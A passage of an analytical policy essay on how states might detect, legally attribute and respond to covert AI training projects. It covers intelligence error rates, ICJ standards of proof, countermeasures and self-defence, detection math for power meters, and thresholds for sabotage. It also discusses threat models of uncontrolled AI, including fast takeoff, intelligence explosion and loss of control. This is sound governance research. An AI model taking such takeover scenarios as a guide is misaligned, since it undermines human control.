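| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | Moderate | False |
| Al-Kibar contained a nuclear reactor | High | Very likely true |
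| The reactor was part of a weapons programme | Low | Not publicly settled |

One of the two high-confidence judgements was wrong, but four ratings are far too few to establish how reliable the confidence scale is. They do show that decision-makers need to ask what a rating is based on. One high rating was based on photographs from inside a building, and the other on claims by a man whom the Americans could not question.

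### Why the cases give no error rate

Three cases are too few to estimate how often early judgements are wrong. If Iraq is the only outright error among them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent, and even that range assumes the three were picked at random from a long list.

Iraq and Biopreparat are not a random sample of early judgements. Iraq is famous because governments went to war after a false finding, and Biopreparat because defectors revealed how much others had missed. When analysts correctly decide that a suspicious factory makes fertiliser, no presidential commission reviews their work. The choice of cases can therefore greatly change how accurate early judgements appear. The WMD Commission also studied Libya and al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, and reported that American intelligence had achieved some solid successes alongside its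 failures.

Calculating how often agencies raise false alarms requires knowing how many innocent sites and programmes they examined, including those they cleared, while calculating how often they miss real programmes requires knowing how many existed, including any that nobody found. Allison and Herzog write that inspectors and national intelligence services kept the odds of undetected nuclear proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. They may well be right, since only nine states have nuclear weapons, but the record would not include a state that began and abandoned a programme in secret.

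Even the number of errors in a single case depends on how one counts. The estimate on Iraq could count as one mistake, or the tubes, the uranium and the mobile laboratories could count as three. These three were linked, because analysts who already believed that Iraq was rebuilding its programmes accepted each new piece of evidence more easily. The failure of 1990 had helped to create that belief, so 1990 and 2002 are not separate tests of the same agencies.

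An AI restraint regime could measure some of its own errors by setting up concealed clusters, with the host governments' agreement, among ordinary data centres. It could then count how many of the clusters its inspectors found and how many innocent sites they accused. This would give a measured error rate for clusters of that kind, but the rate would probably be too low for a hostile state, which could conceal a project for years and would not have agreed to the test.

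## What proof does international law require?

A government can be correct about a rival's secret AI project and still have no legal right to stop it. Under international law, it also matters whether the project breaches an obligation and whether a state is responsible for it.

The usual starting point is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of 34 legal experts. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it, meaning the conduct counts in law as the state's own, and breaches one of its international obligations. Doing nothing can also be a wrongful act if the state had a duty to act.

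"Attributable" has a narrower meaning in international law than "attribution" has in computer security. In Lin's hypothetical case, proving that George carried out the intrusion and that his gang had a friend in Russian intelligence would not establish that Russia was legally responsible.

After an attack like the one on Sony, the main dispute is likely to be about whose conduct it was. With an unfinished AI project, a breach may be harder to prove than attribution, because international law may not prohibit the project.

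### The risk of acting on a mistake

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful because that state broke an obligation first. For example, the injured state might freeze the other government's assets. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, lawyers generally regard the right to take countermeasures as part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

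In its commentary on countermeasures, the International Law Commission (2001) explains that the injured state must first demand that the other state comply, and must offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate and may not involve force. It must aim to make the other state stop or repair the damage, not to punish it. As far as possible, it should choose steps it can later undo, such as freezing assets rather than wrecking a data centre.

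The law makes no allowance for honest mistakes. A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", in the commission's words. If the other state turns out to have done nothing wrong, the countermeasure may itself be a wrongful act. American agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, but that confidence would not have been a defence for countermeasures based on their mistake.

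States can avoid this risk by choosing a response that breaks no obligation. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion, and the commission's examples include embargoes and cutting off voluntary aid. Refusing to sell AI chips to a rival would normally count as retorsion, unless a trade agreement required the sale. A government can therefore restrict chip exports on suspicion alone, but it can take countermeasures only if the other state has actually breached an obligation.

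### How sure does the court have to be?

The commission's articles do not cover rules of evidence. In principle the accusing state must prove its case, although a state that relies on an excuse must prove the excuse. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* distinguishes this burden of proof (who must prove something) from the standard of proof.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has no single standard of proof. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three in its case law. Under the prima facie standard, one side's evidence is enough if the other side doesn't rebut it. Under the preponderance of the evidence standard, a claim has to be more likely true than not. The third standard, which the Court has applied to very serious accusations, requires much stronger evidence.

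**Corfu Channel (1949).** In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines or had arranged for Yugoslavia to lay them. The Court thought that so grave a charge required more certainty than the evidence gave. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned passing ships. Naval experts sent to the coast by the Court had concluded that Albanian lookouts should have noticed anyone laying mines there.

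In the Corfu Channel case, Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, so the International Court of Justice let it rely more heavily on inference. But the facts had to lead logically to a single conclusion and leave no room for reasonable doubt. A state trying to prove that a rival has a hidden data centre would be in a similar position to Britain. Steady electricity use and a row of cooling towers would probably not be enough, since a factory might explain both.

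Britain had also swept the channel for mines three weeks after the explosions, without Albania's permission, partly to secure them as evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. A state that broke into a foreign data centre to prove a violation might likewise violate the host country's sovereignty.

**Nicaragua (1986).** The United States had funded, trained and supplied the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general. It found "no clear evidence" that the United States had controlled the contras closely enough for all their conduct to count as American. It also gave particular weight to officials' public statements that went against their own government's interests. A minister's public admission of a secret AI training run could therefore be better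 evidence than a newspaper report about it.

**Oil Platforms (2003).** In 1987 a missile hit a tanker flying the American flag near Kuwait, and in 1988 a mine damaged an American warship in the Gulf. The United States blamed Iran, attacked Iranian oil platforms and claimed self-defence. It therefore had to prove that Iran was responsible, and the Court decided that it hadn't. Some mines found near the damaged ship had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The FBI's public case over Sony relied on the same kind of match.

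The Court did not state how much proof would have been enough, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised this omission in a separate opinion. She found general agreement that a graver charge needs more convincing evidence, but little else to guide the parties. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds that an implicit standard began to emerge from the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases, but became unclear again after a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda.

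**Bosnian Genocide (2007).** Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had happened and that it was attributable to Serbia. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but not that Serbia had directed them. The Court did find that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, but it applied a less absolute test to that accusation, requiring a high level of certainty appropriate to its seriousness.

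Bosnia asked the Court to order Serbia to hand over uncensored records of its Supreme Defence Council, and the Court declined. An accuser may therefore have to meet a demanding standard of proof without seeing the documents most likely to settle the case.

In both Corfu Channel and Bosnian Genocide, the accuser failed to prove the worst charge and succeeded on a lesser one. A government investigating an AI project might do better to allege that a rival failed to declare a cluster or stop a company than to allege that it was secretly building superintelligence.

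### Does a state have to publish its evidence?

States rarely take cyber attacks to court, so governments usually decide for themselves whether they have enough evidence. Kazakova, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) report in *‘Unpacking’ technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace* that some states see no legal obligation to disclose that evidence. Estonia told the United Nations that attribution is a national political decision based on technical and legal considerations.

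In 2016 Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, argued that a state must act reasonably when it attributes a cyber attack, but doesn't need absolute certainty or have to reveal its evidence before responding. He accepted that a state could be legally responsible for countermeasures based on a mistaken attribution. Jeremy Wright, Britain's attorney general, also said in 2018 that states have no legal duty to publish their evidence for an attribution.

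China puts more emphasis on proof. In July 2021 the United States and its allies accused China of backing an attack on Microsoft's email servers. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that investigators need complete and sufficient evidence before they characterise a cyber incident. A 2015 United Nations report gives this position some support. In it, experts from China, the United States and other countries agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states should be substantiated. The report did not settle whether a government must make its evidence public or may show it privately to the accused state.

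Some other governments fear that powerful states might use their own findings to justify force. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes a dispute at United Nations talks in 2017. Cuba's representative warned that a proposed agreement on international law would legitimise punitive force by states "claiming to be victims". The American representative replied that governments which refused to affirm the rules believed they could act in cyberspace without limits.

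Each side's position also suits its interests. Derian-Toth and colleagues studied a set of public accusations from 2015 to 2020 and found that 75 per cent named China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, while the American government and American companies made more accusations than anyone else. The data come from an English-language list and may miss accusations in other languages. Chinese organisations' reports on Volt Typhoon did not meet the standard their own government recommends.

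Protecting sources may be a stronger reason for secrecy with an unfinished AI project than with a completed attack, because a government needs the evidence while its informant may still be working on the project. A photograph taken inside a data centre might reveal who took it.

A private channel for complaints could help. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint American and Chinese study, uses the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model. The agreement let naval officials complain privately about dangerous manoeuvres and review disputes each year. Private discussions can help officials distinguish an error by one ship's captain from government policy, without public pressure to retaliate. They could also help distinguish a company's unauthorised training run from a national programme.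 But a private complaint could also warn a government that was hiding a project, giving it a chance to move the project.

### When is a state responsible for a private company?

Private conduct is generally not attributable to a state. If investigators prove that a private laboratory has trained a forbidden model, they must also show that the state instructed, directed or controlled the people involved in that specific training to attribute it to the state. In the Nicaragua case, even the contras' heavy dependence on American money was not enough to attribute their conduct to the United States.

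Tax breaks, cheap electricity and government research grants would therefore not make a laboratory's training run an act of the state. State ownership alone would not do so either. The International Law Commission cites a dispute in which a state-owned oil company had seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to the state, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the company to seize the property. A ministry's order to carry out a particular training run would be evidence of such direction.

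An international criminal tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" in the Tadić case in 1999, which required a state to help plan and supervise an armed group's operations and pay for them. The International Court of Justice later rejected that test for state responsibility. The test was also designed for organised military groups, and an AI company may have a very different relationship with its government.

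A government can also adopt private conduct as its own afterwards. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure and prolonged the occupation, so the Court treated the continuing occupation as an act of Iran. If a government discovered a company's forbidden project and decided to keep it running, an accuser could make a similar argument.

A state that did not order, control or adopt an act may still be responsible for its own failure to act. In Corfu Channel the Court recognised that every state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Chatham House (2024) applies similar reasoning to a ransomware attack on Costa Rica, arguing that even if the criminals acted alone, states with influence over them might still be responsible for failing to prevent it.

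An accuser would then need to show what the government knew, or should have known, and what it could have done. The Court held in Corfu Channel that control over territory alone doesn't prove knowledge, and relied on the lookouts as further evidence. For an AI project, similar evidence might be a licence application that officials had read or a warning they had ignored.

A duty to prevent something usually requires a state to do its best, not to guarantee success. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a duty to prevent restricted research. If a court read "prevent" in the usual way, a government that had taken every reasonable step could argue that it had complied even though a company had evaded its inspectors. The treaty would need clearer wording to rule out that defence.

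### If no rule forbids the project

No treaty now prohibits a state from training a very capable AI model. Even if investigators proved beyond doubt that a rival had a huge secret project, there would be no breach. Without a breach, sabotage could not be a lawful countermeasure, which is a serious legal difficulty for MAIM.

A state might argue that states' general duty to prevent harm from their territory already covers dangerous AI. But under the commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, which is too late for a project that might cause a catastrophe. Some related duties apply earlier. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental risks of a road before building it near a river on its border with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua hadn't proved significant harm. A comparable duty to assess the risks of a large training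 run could be breached before anyone was hurt, but no court has recognised one.

The saboteur could instead plead necessity, which excuses breaking an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967, after other measures had failed, Britain bombed the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which had run aground outside British waters and was leaking oil towards Cornwall. Britain offered no legal justification, but no government protested, and the commission treats the episode as an example of necessity.

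A state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong, but the peril must be "objectively established", the act must be the only way to prevent it, and the act must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Scientific disagreement doesn't rule out the plea if the peril is clearly established on the evidence reasonably available at the time. In a case about dams on the Danube, the Court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Many AI researchers fear a catastrophe, but their fear doesn't show that one particular project will certainly cause it.

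A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. The United States and China both have companies building advanced AI, so each would have trouble arguing that the danger came only from the other's project. The plea was not meant to get around the rules on military force, so at most it might excuse a limited operation, such as corrupting the data in a training run.

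### If a treaty forbids it

Preparing for an unlawful act is often legal unless a treaty prohibits the preparation itself. In the Danube case, Czechoslovakia spent almost a year building works to divert the river, but the Court held that the breach began only with the diversion, because Czechoslovakia could have abandoned the works before then. By the same reasoning, installing AI chips would not breach a treaty that banned only large training runs.

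Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require chip clusters above a certain size to be registered. An investigator who found an unregistered cluster of that size would have evidence of a violation without knowing what the chips were computing. The government would be responsible if it ran the cluster itself or had failed in its own duty to enforce the rule.

The Syrian case shows how much difference a declaration rule can make. American analysts had only low confidence that the al-Kibar reactor was for weapons, but Syria had a duty to declare its nuclear facilities. In June 2011 the IAEA's governing board found that Syria had violated this duty by not declaring the reactor, and the board did not need to prove that anyone planned to build a bomb.

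A treaty could also count several linked training runs together. Under the commission's rule for wrongs made up of many acts, a breach occurs once enough acts have taken place, and it then dates back to the first. This could prevent a government from dividing a run into parts and treating each part as a separate, lawful run. Investigators would still have to prove that the parts belonged together.

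The parties to an AI treaty would need to know who may respond to a breach. The International Law Commission wrote its rules on countermeasures for injured states, and called countermeasures by other states controversial. A breach of a disarmament treaty can count as an injury to every party, because each gives something up on the understanding that the others will too. The parties to an AI treaty could probably make the same argument, but they could avoid the dispute by agreeing on inspections and responses in the treaty itself.

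### If a state claims self-defence

The United Nations Charter generally forbids states from using force unless the Security Council has authorised it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. The Council can act against a threat to peace without finding that anyone has broken a rule, but the United States and China could each veto action against its own AI project.

Governments disagree about whether self-defence can begin before an attack. The usual test comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use Webster's words to define an imminent attack, although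 the International Law Commission regards the incident as a case of necessity rather than self-defence, from a time when the law on force was very different.

In a 2005 paper on United Nations reform, China accepted force without the Security Council's authorisation only in self-defence against an armed attack, and argued that the Council should decide whether an urgent threat exists. Britain accepts self-defence against imminent attacks. In 2017 Wright endorsed a list of factors for judging imminence, including how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do and whether there will be another opportunity to stop it.

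The last factor gives the best argument for striking an AI project early. If a finished system could defeat any response, the final chance to act might come during its training. But training a model is not an armed attack, so the attacking state would need evidence that its rival meant to use the model for one. If the attacking state instead feared that its rival would lose control of the model, there might be no planned attack, which leaves loss of control, one of the main dangers behind MAIM, without a convincing legal justification for using force.

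States have attacked unfinished projects before. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq was building at Osirak and claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Few governments criticised Israel's bombing of al-Kibar in 2007. Israel did not officially acknowledge it until 2018, so until then other governments had no public legal claim to accept or reject.

Proof of who carried out a cyber attack can come too late for self-defence. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries within a day. The United States publicly blamed North Korea seven months later. Finlay and Payne, in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*, suggest that such a delay could have made a response in self-defence unlawful even if the attack had been serious enough to allow one. By contrast, a finding about an unfinished AI project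 that comes early enough to stop the project may come too early to show that an attack is imminent.

### Should graver accusations need stronger proof?

The main argument for requiring stronger proof is that an accusation can have serious consequences for the accused. A finding that a government is secretly building a catastrophic weapon could lead to sanctions or war, and a mistaken finding could harm innocent people. Finlay and Payne warn that a victim of a cyber attack might retaliate against an innocent country and start a wider conflict.

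They also see a danger in requiring too much proof. If states can never prove enough to respond lawfully, attackers can act with impunity, and victims will probably retaliate in secret anyway. The genocide judgments have drawn similar criticism. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) finds that the Court required fully conclusive evidence and allowed little flexibility, even though the perpetrators' intent is difficult to prove.

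The objection is stronger for an unfinished AI project. The Court decided the Bosnian case nearly twelve years after Srebrenica, when it could no longer prevent the killings. A training run may last only weeks or months, and the best evidence of what a model can do may not exist until training is finished. A government that waited for fully conclusive proof might not get it until the project had already caused a disaster.

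Finlay and Payne propose that the proof required should depend on how a state wants to respond. A state that wanted to use force would still have to meet a strict test, while one pursuing legal or diplomatic remedies could rely on weaker evidence. They would also allow some countermeasures against a country whose territory attackers had used, even without evidence that its government was involved. This would encourage governments to help with investigations, but it could also penalise one that had done everything it reasonably could.

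For AI projects, it seems better to vary the standard of proof with the response than only with the gravity of the accusation. A rival might use even a seemingly minor offence, such as failing to register a cluster, as grounds for bombing the site. An attack should require stronger evidence than an inspection, though how much evidence each requires also depends on the harm a mistake would cause.

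A lower standard of proof would not remove the risk of taking countermeasures on a mistaken finding. The commission's articles allow states to agree on special rules between themselves, so a treaty could make a limited, reversible response lawful if the evidence met an agreed test, even if the suspicion later proved false. Without such a provision, a government that acted early and was wrong could be the only one to have broken the law.

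## What is an early warning worth if it may be false?

Simple decision theory can help a government choose between acting on a doubtful warning and waiting for proof. Nobody can measure the consequences of either choice precisely, but the arithmetic shows how sure a government would need to be before taking a given step.

### When is acting worth it?

Suppose an intelligence service warns that a data centre is running a forbidden AI project, and let p be the probability that the warning is correct. Let F be the loss caused by acting against an innocent project, and L the loss prevented by acting against a forbidden one.

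A government that acts will pay F if the project is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. A government that does nothing will suffer L if the project is real, so its expected cost is pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F/(F + L)

Only the ratio of F to L matters, so we can set L at 100. Inspecting an innocent site wastes some time and annoys its owner, so F might be 1. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1 per cent, assuming that inspectors who find a real project can get it stopped. Ordering a site to suspend work during an investigation would harm an innocent owner more; if F is 20, the threshold is about 17 per cent. Sabotaging an innocent data centre might bring retaliation, so F might be 300, which would make the threshold 75 per cent.

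These figures are invented. A state might also retaliate after an attack on a real project, so L must be the attacker's gain minus the damage from retaliation. The attack might also fail. Wildeford points out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. If sabotage works only half the time, L falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises to 86 per cent.

A similar formula applies to cyber attacks that have already happened. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models a victim deciding whether to blame an attacker publicly without knowing whether this would hurt the attacker. The victim gains g if the blame hurts the attacker and loses C if it doesn't. It loses n if it stays silent, for example because voters are angry that their government has done nothing. The victim should assign blame publicly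 if the probability that this would hurt the attacker is above (C − n)/(g + C).

If silence carries no penalty, this threshold has the same form as F/(F + L). Pressure to respond lowers it. With C at 60 and g at 40, for example, the threshold falls from 60 per cent when n is 0 to 50 per cent when n is 10. A government might feel the same pressure if a warning about a secret AI project leaked to the press.

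The formula omits the damage from the cyber attack because the victim has already suffered it. With an unfinished AI project, preventing damage is the main reason to act, so a government might reasonably act against a project on weaker evidence than it would need to punish an attack.

The probability p must refer to whatever would justify the response. American officials were confident that al-Kibar contained a reactor, but President Bush wanted to know whether it was part of a weapons programme. Likewise, power readings do not show whether a training run is forbidden or lawful. If half of all undeclared training runs were lawful, a 47 per cent chance that a site was training would mean only about a 23 per cent chance of a violation.

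### How many alarms would be true?

Suppose inspectors have put power meters on 1,000 data centres whose operators claim to run only inference, and one of the centres is secretly training a forbidden model. That number is plausible, since Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and other estimates go as high as 1,325.

Kimpson and colleagues give two sets of figures for their meter. In one, the meter detects 96 per cent of training and raises false alarms at 1 per cent of innocent sites. If one of 1,000 sites is training a model, the inspectors can expect 0.96 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so an alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real.

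In the other case, the meter detects 87 per cent of training and raises false alarms at 0.1 per cent of innocent sites. The inspectors can expect 0.87 real alarms and about one false alarm, so an alarm has a 47 per cent chance of being real.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real | Inspect (1%)? | Suspend work (17%)? | Sabotage (75%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1% | 9% | Yes | No | No |
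| 87% | 0.1% | 47% | Yes | Yes | No |

An alarm from either test justifies an inspection but falls far short of justifying sabotage. The second test misses more violations, but its alarms are much more believable because it flags far fewer innocent sites. When violations are rare, catching more of them does little to make an alarm more credible. Even if the first test caught every violation, the chance that an alarm was real would still be only 9 per cent.

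The two sets of simulated figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers five minutes without concealment and the second covers a day with concealment.

The example also assumes that inspectors know how many sites are in violation. They would not, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share of sites in violation | Chance an alarm is real (96% detection, 1% false alarms) | Chance an alarm is real (87% detection, 0.1% false alarms) |
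|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 90% |

An analyst whose estimate of the base rate is off by a factor of ten could treat an alarm as almost certainly real when the chance is closer to 50 per cent. In the top row, an alarm from the first test has just under a 1 per cent chance of being real, which is too low to justify even an inspection at the costs assumed above.

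Nobody knows the base rate of covert AI projects, and monitoring would change it. A state planning a forbidden project would probably avoid any building with an inspector's meter, so violations might be rarer at monitored sites than elsewhere.

### What does a second piece of evidence add?

Odds make it easier to combine evidence. In the 1,000-site example, the odds that a site is in violation start at 1 to 999. The first meter raises an alarm at 96 per cent of violating sites and 1 per cent of innocent ones, so an alarm is 96 times as likely at a violating site as at an innocent one. Multiplying the starting odds by 96 gives 96 to 999, which is the same 9 per cent probability as before.

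Suppose inspectors learn that a site has bought networking equipment that they think a violating site is ten times as likely to buy as a compliant one. If this evidence is independent of the meter, they can multiply the odds by ten again. The probability of a violation then rises from 9 to 49 per cent with the first meter, and from 47 to 90 per cent with the second. Only 90 per cent is high enough to justify sabotage at the assumed costs.

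Evidence can also lower the probability. Suppose an inspection would detect 80 per cent of real projects and never produce a false accusation. If the second meter raises an alarm and the inspectors then find nothing, the chance of a violation falls from 47 per cent to about 15 per cent. Some chance remains because the inspectors would miss one real project in five.

This multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence can go wrong independently. A second alarm from the same meter may have the same innocent cause as the first, such as other work with a rhythm like that of training. An analyst who treated two such alarms as independent would raise the 9 per cent to 90 per cent, although the inspectors might have learned almost nothing new. American analysts made a similar mistake with Curveball's reports.

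Watching for longer does not solve this problem. Suppose that five of the 999 innocent sites do harmless work that always triggers the meter. Even with the better test, inspectors can then expect six false alarms instead of one, and an alarm is only 13 per cent likely to be real. Another month of readings from the same meters would not clear those five sites, so the inspectors need another kind of evidence, such as the sites' contracts or a look inside.

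### Should a government wait?

A government can often wait for more evidence before it does anything drastic. An informant may come forward, or inspectors may get into the suspected site. But while the government waits, the project may finish or move out of reach.

Let r be the chance that a real project becomes impossible to stop while the government waits. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that waiting shows for certain whether the project is real, and that the government then attacks only if it is. Waiting costs it L only if the project is real and has become unstoppable, so the expected cost is p × r × L. Attacking at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Attacking at once is therefore better only if:

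p > F/(F + rL)

This formula replaces L in the earlier one with rL, the part of the loss that delay might make unavoidable. When F is 300 and L is 100, the threshold for immediate sabotage depends on r as follows.

| Chance that waiting makes a real project unstoppable | Probability needed to justify immediate sabotage |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 33% | 90% |
| 10% | 97% |
| 1% | 99.7% |

So a government that is 90 per cent sure may still do better to wait. It would give up a small chance of stopping a real project to avoid attacking an innocent one.

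Waiting rarely settles the question completely. The less a government can expect to learn by waiting, the weaker the case for delay. If it would learn nothing, the threshold is 75 per cent again. Gathering evidence can also be dangerous. AI Frontiers notes that some botched Cold War spy missions almost led to serious escalation, and that spying on a rival's AI progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead.

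The most important number is r, which depends on how fast the project is moving. AI Frontiers warns of a "fast takeoff", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as an AI system improving from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. It argues that spying probably could not produce a clear picture in time. If takeoff were that fast, r would be close to 100 per cent and there would be little point in waiting. But a warning that arrived after takeoff had begun would also be nearly useless, because the government would not have time to organise an attack. Early warnings are most useful against projects that take months or years.

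### How fast could a hidden project move?

The most detailed recent estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research foundation. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the foundation's proposal for this delay on 9 July.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) summarises a supplement to the scenario on covert projects. The two countries would trace existing chips through customer records and put them in data centres that both could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. Even if China hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, it would take "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which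 AI systems improve AI so quickly that no one else can keep up.

Such a long delay would result mainly from a shortage of computing power. If a hidden project had 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, everyone else together would have about 66 times as many. If progress depended only on computing power, the hidden project would need 11 years to do what the others could do together in two months. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated than this.

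Rodriguez and Cox report a similar view in their summary of an interview about the plan. On this view, about 99 per cent of the computing capacity that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with projects run openly.

If a hidden project needs more than ten years, investigators usually have time to spend six months checking a warning. If the project has a 1 per cent chance of becoming unstoppable in those six months, the threshold for immediate sabotage is 99.7 per cent, as shown in the table above.

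Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario himself, also fears that without an agreement, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could happen in the late 2020s or early 2030s and take only a year or two. The two estimates are compatible because they describe different projects. The fast one would have most of the world's best chips and nobody restraining it, while the slow one would have only the chips its government had managed to hide. A treaty that controlled nearly all the chips would therefore give its members time to investigate warnings. States relying on MAIM would not control a rival's chips, so they would have to plan for the faster case.

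The ten-year figure calls for caution because it depends on the 1.5 per cent, which is an estimate of how well governments would find chips under an agreement that does not exist. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves about a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5 per cent of the world total, although governments with access to sales records should do better. If a covert project had 5 per cent of the chips, and progress were proportional to computing power, ten years would become three.

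A better algorithm could shorten the time further. In an online discussion of the scenario, one commenter argued that unrestricted research would probably lead to a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power. Barnett found that about half the innovations behind two leading models took very little computing power, which gives some support to the first commenter. But a method invented on a few chips may still need thousands to produce a powerful model.

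The estimate also becomes less reliable over time. Alexander writes that AI which takes a city-sized data centre to train today may eventually need only the equipment of a university laboratory, and that no agreement could then be verified. On this estimate, a covert project that started when the treaty did would need more than a decade, but one that started ten years later would begin with better methods and so could take less time.

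Participants in the discussion also debated a stricter plan to dismantle the world's AI chip factories. One of them, who seems to be an author of the scenario, thought a hidden project with 100,000 chips might then become dangerous by about 2040, because its rivals would not be advancing. A commenter replied that spies were more than 70 per cent likely to discover such a project, in his view. He added that most AI chips wear out after about five years and that a hidden project would struggle to replace them. The 70 per cent is only his guess, but if the chips do wear out that quickly, a ten-year project would have to keep buying more, which would give investigators more chances to notice it.

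### What if the stakes are enormous?

The threshold falls as L rises. Someone who believes a secret AI project could kill everyone might set L at 1,000,000 while leaving the harm from mistaken sabotage at 300. The threshold would then be 0.03 per cent, low enough for almost any rumour to justify an attack.

The calculation would justify attacks even without a rumour. In the 1,000-site example, each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of being in violation before anyone looks at the meters. That is already above the threshold, so wrecking all 1,000 data centres to stop one would be justified. This conclusion is a good reason to doubt the numbers used in the calculation.

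The main mistake is to assume that inaction would do enormous harm but an attack only modest harm. Wildeford notes that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. A strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could therefore also lead to a catastrophe.

Suppose a nuclear war would be just as bad as the AI catastrophe, and that sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of starting one. Sabotage is then better than holding back only if the project has a more than 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, however bad the two disasters would be.

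The chance that a project will cause a disaster is much lower than the chance that it exists. Suppose an alarm is 47 per cent likely to be correct, and one real project in five would end in catastrophe if left alone. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.4 per cent, slightly too low to justify the attack. A government would also have to consider whether sabotage would work, and whether someone else would build the same system a year later.

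The argument from enormous stakes is much more convincing when the response does little harm and can be reversed. If L is very large, governments should inspect even on weak evidence, because an unnecessary inspection does not start a war. They should also spend a lot of money on getting better evidence. They should be more hesitant about attacking, because a mistaken attack could be as catastrophic as the danger they fear.

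### Why fear of an attack can cause one

The calculations so far have treated the rival's behaviour as fixed. AI Frontiers describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each side expects the other to attack. A government that believes its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence may expect an attack and conclude that it should attack first. The rival can reason the same way, which makes both sides more nervous.

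The blame formula of Edwards and colleagues helps to show how this would work. In their model, the cost of inaction is mostly damage to a government's reputation. In the spiral, it is the chance of being attacked. If n is the expected loss from waiting to be attacked, and attacking first would prevent that loss, the threshold for sabotage becomes:

p > (F − n)/(F + L)

Suppose a state would lose 400 if it were attacked. If it thinks the chance of an attack is 25 per cent, n is 100 and its threshold falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Its rival notices the change and becomes more likely to attack. When the first state raises its estimate to 50 per cent, its threshold falls to 25 per cent, and at 75 per cent the threshold reaches zero. Each state would then attack even if it were certain that the other had no forbidden project. Better evidence about data centres would not help much at that point,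 because the states would be acting out of fear of each other.

This reasoning assumes that attacking first protects the attacker, which seems doubtful for sabotage. Wrecking a rival's data centre would not destroy its missiles or stop its hackers from wrecking yours, and it would give the rival a reason to retaliate. Attacking first makes more sense if the data centre is about to produce a decisive weapon. The spiral is therefore most dangerous when both sides believe that superintelligence is very close and that whoever has it will win.

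In a comment below Wildeford's essay, someone who appears to have worked on the MAIM proposal replies to some of these concerns. The commenter argues that states would tell each other in advance which projects they consider intolerable, such as using thousands of AI systems to do AI research without human researchers, which the proposal calls an intelligence recursion. The commenter expects such a recursion to take months, and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it. States could adjust the red lines through official and unofficial talks as the technology changed.

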